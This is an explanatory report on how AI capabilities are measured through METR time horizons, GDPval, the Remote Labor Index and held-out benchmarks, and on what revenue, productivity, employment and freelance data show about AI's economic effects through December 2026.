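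GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was more predictable than a 50% success rate might suggest. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore score at least 0.67 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, where 1 means perfectly predictable and 0 means a coin flip.

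Time horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4's was about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

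METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate any eight-hour job. The people it timed were new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would have. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

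METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Its 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, but little about how much longer.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. If a task takes an engineer a month of 160 working hours, four attempts at $100 an hour would cost $64,000, and some of those attempts would probably fail. METR could use experts' estimates instead, but that would make the times less reliable for long tasks, where accuracy matters most for measuring the newest models.

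Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with several treatments of those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which outsiders cannot check without more data.

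Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

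Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. On the RLI, a model's success rate stays level or rises slightly as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety says a skilled person can quickly transcribe music or test a real-time game, but current models can't do either. Models can finish some digital art and programming tasks in minutes when a person would need hours. On this evidence, an employer could not use METR's number to decide how long a design project to give an AI.

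METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

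Tasks like these are hard to measure because no program can decide whether a new evaluation is useful. Experts have to read each one, which takes time, and they may disagree. Laboratories have a similar problem in training, because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result. Models may therefore keep improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to measure. If so, results on METR's original tasks would increasingly overstate progress in work that depends on judgement.

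AI companies' own data suggest that the gap is already large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models can handle in OpenAI's and Google's internal work with horizons based on METR's tests, at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from a general capability index, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anybody, which would make the companies' figures too low. But even if these problems exaggerated the gap tenfold, models would still have handled tasks about three times as long in METR's tests as at work.

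### Which occupations the tests cover

GDPval covers the widest range of work of the five tests. OpenAI puts the combined pay of its 44 occupations at about $3 trillion a year. But each occupation has 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it, so private investigators count as much in the average as software developers. None of the five tests includes physical work. The RLI is limited to projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, which is why so many of them involve design, video or music.

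Most tests of AI agents are narrower still. In 2026, Zora Wang and colleagues mapped more than 72,000 tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations and found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Programming tasks are easy to score automatically, and AI companies need the results for their own products. An average score across popular agent benchmarks is therefore mainly evidence about software work, even when the benchmarks have very different names.

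Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that benchmarks should not aim for wide coverage. They work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose benchmark GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. These include chip design, law and quantitative trading, but not government or real estate. Kan and colleagues say that many tasks are already not worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2.

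GDPx is therefore a sensible test for a company choosing an expensive model for one of those fields. It is less suitable for estimating the effect on the whole economy. By Hulten's arithmetic, a cheap model that slightly speeds up ordinary office work could raise national output more than an expensive one that excels at chip design.

### Published and held-out tasks

OpenAI has published 220 of GDPval's tasks, and all 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public. Outsiders can check whether published tasks are realistic, but AI developers can also train or tune their models on them, intentionally or not. Testers can avoid this by keeping tasks private. Only 10 of the RLI's 240 projects, for example, are public.

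Mercor has compared models' scores on the original public version of GDPval with their scores on its own extended version.

| Model | Public version | Mercor's version | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

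Fable 5 came last of these five models on the public version and first on Mercor's, while Grok 4.6 fell from first to third. Every score may have fallen because Mercor's tasks are harder. Difficulty less clearly explains why Grok 4.6 lost almost twice as many points as Fable 5, unless the new tasks happened to suit Fable 5. One plausible explanation is that developers of the other models had tuned them more closely to the public tasks.

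The table alone cannot prove this. Mercor does not explain on its leaderboard how it wrote or graded the new tasks, or whether it keeps them private. Mercor also sells expert-made data to AI companies, so it benefits when they lose confidence in public tests. A good check would be to test models trained before OpenAI published GDPval on both versions. Those models could not have learned from the public tasks, so if they scored lower on Mercor's tasks, the gap would show how much harder those tasks are.

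Even without that check, a lead of a point or two on a public test is a poor reason to choose a model. Four of the five models scored within 1.5 points of one another on the public version but differed by up to 5.1 points on Mercor's version.

### Human and automated grading

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the RLI's developers tried to replace them with an AI agent. The agent inspected the tested model's files and the freelancer's, then decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The developers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work by four earlier models, the same share that human graders had accepted.

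The automated judge greatly overrated newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A company could therefore use such a judge to find the better of two models, but not to decide whether either could replace a freelancer.

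One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automated judge can go wrong. A client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around it to discover this. AI agents are still weak at using such programs, so an AI judge can miss faults that an AI worker leaves.

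OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. Human grading also has weaknesses. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how GDPval's experts compared the work. Some may have judged it as a paying customer would, while others may have preferred whichever file looked more polished.

### Can an academic score stand in for an economic one?

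Academic tests are usually much easier to grade than client work, so it would be useful if they predicted how well a model does paid work. In Zhu's August 2026 analysis of twelve benchmarks, the four economic ones did not form a separate factor. The four were GDPval, two customer service simulations, and Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete jobs by typing computer commands.

Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks predict the economic ones by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and estimating each model's score on it from the remaining eleven. One set of predictions used only the model's average on those eleven. Another used three factors, which are weighted combinations of benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together. With three factors, two models with the same average can get different predictions if their strengths differ.

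The single average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. If models' scores on an economic test had a standard deviation of 10 points, using the three factors would reduce the typical prediction error from about 4.7 points to 4.3. The improvement is small, but its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The three factors did better with linear methods, which were the most accurate overall, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

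These results are compatible. A separate economic factor would have to account for a lot of shared variation to count under Zhu's rule, especially with only 96 model configurations, but a much weaker pattern can still make predictions slightly more accurate. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight academic benchmarks, so the extra information is not specifically economic.

An academic score is therefore a reasonable guide to economic scores when the models are very different, such as one from 2024 and one from 2026. Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in economic scores. An academic score is much less useful to a buyer choosing between two current models, because an error of four or five points could easily be larger than the real difference between them.

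Even the 77% probably overstates how well academic tests predict economic scores, because whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. The study did not try to predict economic scores from academic ones alone. Tests designed around particular jobs may predict better. Zhu cites Wan and colleagues' comparison of ten models, in which benchmarks built around occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks in most cases.

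A correlation also cannot show whether a model is good enough to use. If every model's economic score were 20 points lower, the correlations would be the same, but the models would be much less useful to employers. In Hong's November test, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's general capability index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

### From tasks to whole jobs

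GDPval and the RLI avoid some of these problems because their graders compare the AI's output with a professional's work. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham concluded that progress on GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents should correlate with real usefulness. But they thought that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

All three tests give the AI its instructions at the start and don't let it ask questions, a design Shunyu Yao had criticised in tests generally. They also leave out the company policies, strategy and other projects that employees must consider.

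Brand and Burnham expect AI with near-perfect scores to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. The account manager in the GDPval example could get a quote from an AI in minutes, but would still have to find the customer, learn their needs and take responsibility for the price. If preparing quotes takes one day of the manager's five-day week, a perfect AI would free that day, minus the time spent checking its work, and the company would still need somebody for the other four.

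## What revenue, productivity and employment show by December 2026

Tests of paid work can only suggest what AI might do for an employer. Sales, productivity and employment figures show what has happened since employers started using it, although many other things also affect them.

### Users and revenue

OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion users in October 2026, but that count is monthly, so it includes people who open the app only once a month.

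According to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), 46% of US adults surveyed in mid-2025 used language models at work. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) estimates that people did only 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025.

Revenue has grown even faster than use. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at the current rate) of $100 billion. Anthropic probably accounted for about half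 of that or a little more, since its annualised revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

An AI company's revenue can differ widely from what its customers gain. Suppose a restaurant owner used to pay a freelancer $200 to translate a menu and now does it with a $20 AI subscription. The AI company earns $20, the freelancer loses $200, and the owner saves $180, minus the time spent checking the translation. If another owner buys the same subscription and never uses it, the AI company still earns $20, but that owner gains nothing. Revenue can also understate AI's value because companies give much of their consumer AI away and competition from free models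 keeps prices down.

Revenue also doesn't measure how much the economy gains. GDP counts final products and leaves out what one business buys from another to make them. If a software company charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $40 of it, the two companies have combined revenue of $140, but the sale adds only $100 to GDP. If the customer would have bought the software anyway, AI has added nothing to GDP. $100 billion a year in revenue is only about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy.

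Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that only technology firms are benefiting from AI so far and that mainstream companies are cutting back on AI spending (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*). Anthropic's sales grew by almost half in a single quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a general cutback. But technology firms could be doing most of the buying, and the sales total doesn't separate them from other customers.

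### Productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first official estimate of productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026. On December 8 the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 2.4%. Within the quarter, output per hour rose by about 1.2%, or 4.9% at an annualised rate, the highest since 2020. Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that quarterly figures are volatile.

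Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. The increase of 0.8 points over the previous cycle is close to the 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expected from AI. But the current cycle began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the increase. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

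AI could be raising productivity without a visible effect on these figures. If the tasks in Todd's 5.7% took up 5.7% of working time, and AI cut that time by a quarter, output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. That is about half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who helped estimate in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, now expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. For example, a café that serves 20% more customers with the same staff on a busy day has higher output per hour, even though its methods haven't improved. On this adjusted measure,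 productivity grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, while the headline figure was 1.8%.

Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 1.8% is an annualised rate for one quarter and the 0.2% covers a whole year. Frey also describes the adjusted series as labour productivity but links to the bank's page on total factor productivity, which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment. Both figures predate the faster growth of 2026.

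Frey attributes weak growth to a "verification tax", the time people spend checking AI's work. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can make things up, including court cases. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing fabricated citations, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did. Frey also cites METR's trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and METR's later data, though unreliable, suggest that AI saves time. Checking does take time, but Frey's forecast requires that time to stay high even as models make fewer mistakes.

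### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment, even if nobody uses the computers inside. Messer (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres, chips and power in 2025, and argues that growth would look flatter without this spending. The direct contribution to GDP is smaller than the amount spent, though, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, the project adds $40 million to US GDP.

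US GDP grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios reported in November that the upward revision partly reflected investment in AI. This investment is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but only higher output or lower costs at the businesses using it would show that it already is.

Messer, who runs an AI company, expects those gains to appear in the productivity data within five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers. This is the J-curve argument that businesses must reorganise before a new technology raises productivity. Unlike many versions, Messer's includes a deadline, so the data can eventually disprove it.

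### Do the national accounts miss an AI economy?

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) approach the question from the production side. They estimate how much electricity US data centres use for AI, convert it into hours of chip time, and multiply those hours by the chips' rental price. They then adjust for how much more AI each dollar buys.

| Growth in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
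|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| AI output, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The last row depends on the measure of quality. The price of a given amount of text from a model with a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 35 each year. But models also wrote answers about 2.2 times as long, so the price of an answer fell by a factor of only 16. Spending on AI computing grew by a factor of about 2.4, so the quality-adjusted output of models in use grew by a factor of roughly 2.4 × 16, or 39. Training grew more slowly, which lowers the combined figure.

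Korinek and McKelvey also treat the AI industry as a separate economy that trades with the human one. In 2025 it produced about $164 billion of AI services and invested $110 billion in training new models. Subtracting the $23 billion of electricity and labour it imported, they get an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, roughly 0.8% of US GDP. Adjusted for quality, this total also grew by more than 2,600% that year.

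When answers cost a sixteenth as much, a dollar doesn't necessarily buy sixteen times as much value, because people will probably ask their most important questions first and the last ones may be worth almost nothing. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes this objection, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that the connection between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that official figures could have understated growth by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but only if every improvement in AI passed straight into final products. They do not claim that measurement errors already change the headline figures materially.

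Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the work in the newsletter Import AI and said he could not reconcile AI's capabilities with an economy that stays normal. A reader replied that GDP already includes all consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what AI adds outside these categories. The reader is right about the dollars people spend, but real GDP also depends on price indexes. If these miss a fall in the price of AI that households buy, real GDP understates how much households are getting. For AI that businesses buy, a similar error mostly assigns growth to the wrong industry and leaves the national total unchanged.

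Frey and Korinek could therefore both be right about the present. The United States can produce far more AI each year while the people who use it get only a little more done. Korinek and McKelvey expect the measurement problem to become serious if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, because AI's benefits would no longer be limited by how much people can do with it.

### Employment

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count relies on the reasons companies give, and some may blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales while others avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employment is 319,000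 jobs above trend, so building AI may so far have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring and names AI as a possible cause.

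The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. For a group of 50 million jobs, assuming growth of 1.5% a year instead of 1% creates a gap of 1.6 million jobs after six years, even if AI has no effect. Companies also hired an unusually large number of office workers in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply. The decline began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had reorganised around it.

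Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen provide better evidence, because they compare groups of workers within the same companies. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider, up to September 2025. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable. If a company cut all its young staff equally because sales were poor, the comparison would show no effect.

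The pattern also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks by itself instead of helping people do them. Something else could still have reduced demand for junior programmers in particular. Part of the relative fall can also come from growth in the comparison group rather than lost jobs. But the results are consistent with employers using AI for work they once gave to beginners. Frey worries that this will eventually leave companies short of experts who can check AI's output.

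### Freelance work

Freelancing should respond to AI sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers across about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less predictive of whom clients would hire, while hourly rates became more predictive. Clients may be paying less for skill because AI lets weaker freelancers produce acceptable work.

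Counts of job postings show much larger falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found declines of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Entry-level postings fell by a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But postings of all kinds fell by 19.1% in the same period, so much of the drop may have had causes that affected the whole site, such as clients moving elsewhere. Upwork's managers did say that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

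Those small contracts are probably easier to automate than the larger projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients can also accept worse work from a chatbot than from a freelancer if the chatbot is almost free. Demand for freelancers can therefore fall before AI matches professional work, and an automation rate would not predict that fall.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, is more optimistic. It found that demand was shifting, that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But Huxiu reports that average revenue per contract for generative AI and creative work on Upwork fell by 13% in a year, while the number of contracts rose by 90%. These findings are compatible if AI-related projects pay more than other projects but less than they used to. Both companies behind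 the study benefit if freelancers see AI as an opportunity. The larger budgets also don't show that translators who lost work are getting the AI projects.

### AI research

AI's largest effect on any kind of work may be in AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3.

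METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is only 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the speedup. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR took no payment for the assessment. It says much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI.

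In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would imply for individual researchers. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps contributing one unit, methods have to contribute three for total progress to double from two to four.

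Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling progress with the same compute therefore takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

The answer depends heavily on the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods have to contribute 1.8 units, and the same formula gives a labour gain of about 3.2 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, but programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself*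 calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Even if AI made 10,000 researchers ten times as productive, the gain would hardly register in national statistics. It would be equivalent to adding 90,000 workers, about 0.05% of the US workforce. The effect could become much larger if the models those researchers build help everybody else, but that would show up later, in other industries.

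### Which forecasts were too low

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
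| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
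| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, although Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic.

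These misses are correlated. In early 2025, forecasters did not know whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and many assumed a pace between the old and the new. The faster pace continued, so most of their capability forecasts were too low.

Forecasters do not appear to have underestimated the effects on the whole economy, but that prediction was easier to get right because nobody had to specify how large a "large" effect would be. Anything short of a boom or mass unemployment would fit. December's productivity revision, which came after Todd's article, does not change the result much, since growth of 2.4% is close to the long-run average. The forecast for AI's use at work is a stricter test because it was numerical. Actual use was about 40% higher than expected, whereas the FrontierMath score was almost three times what Todd had predicted.
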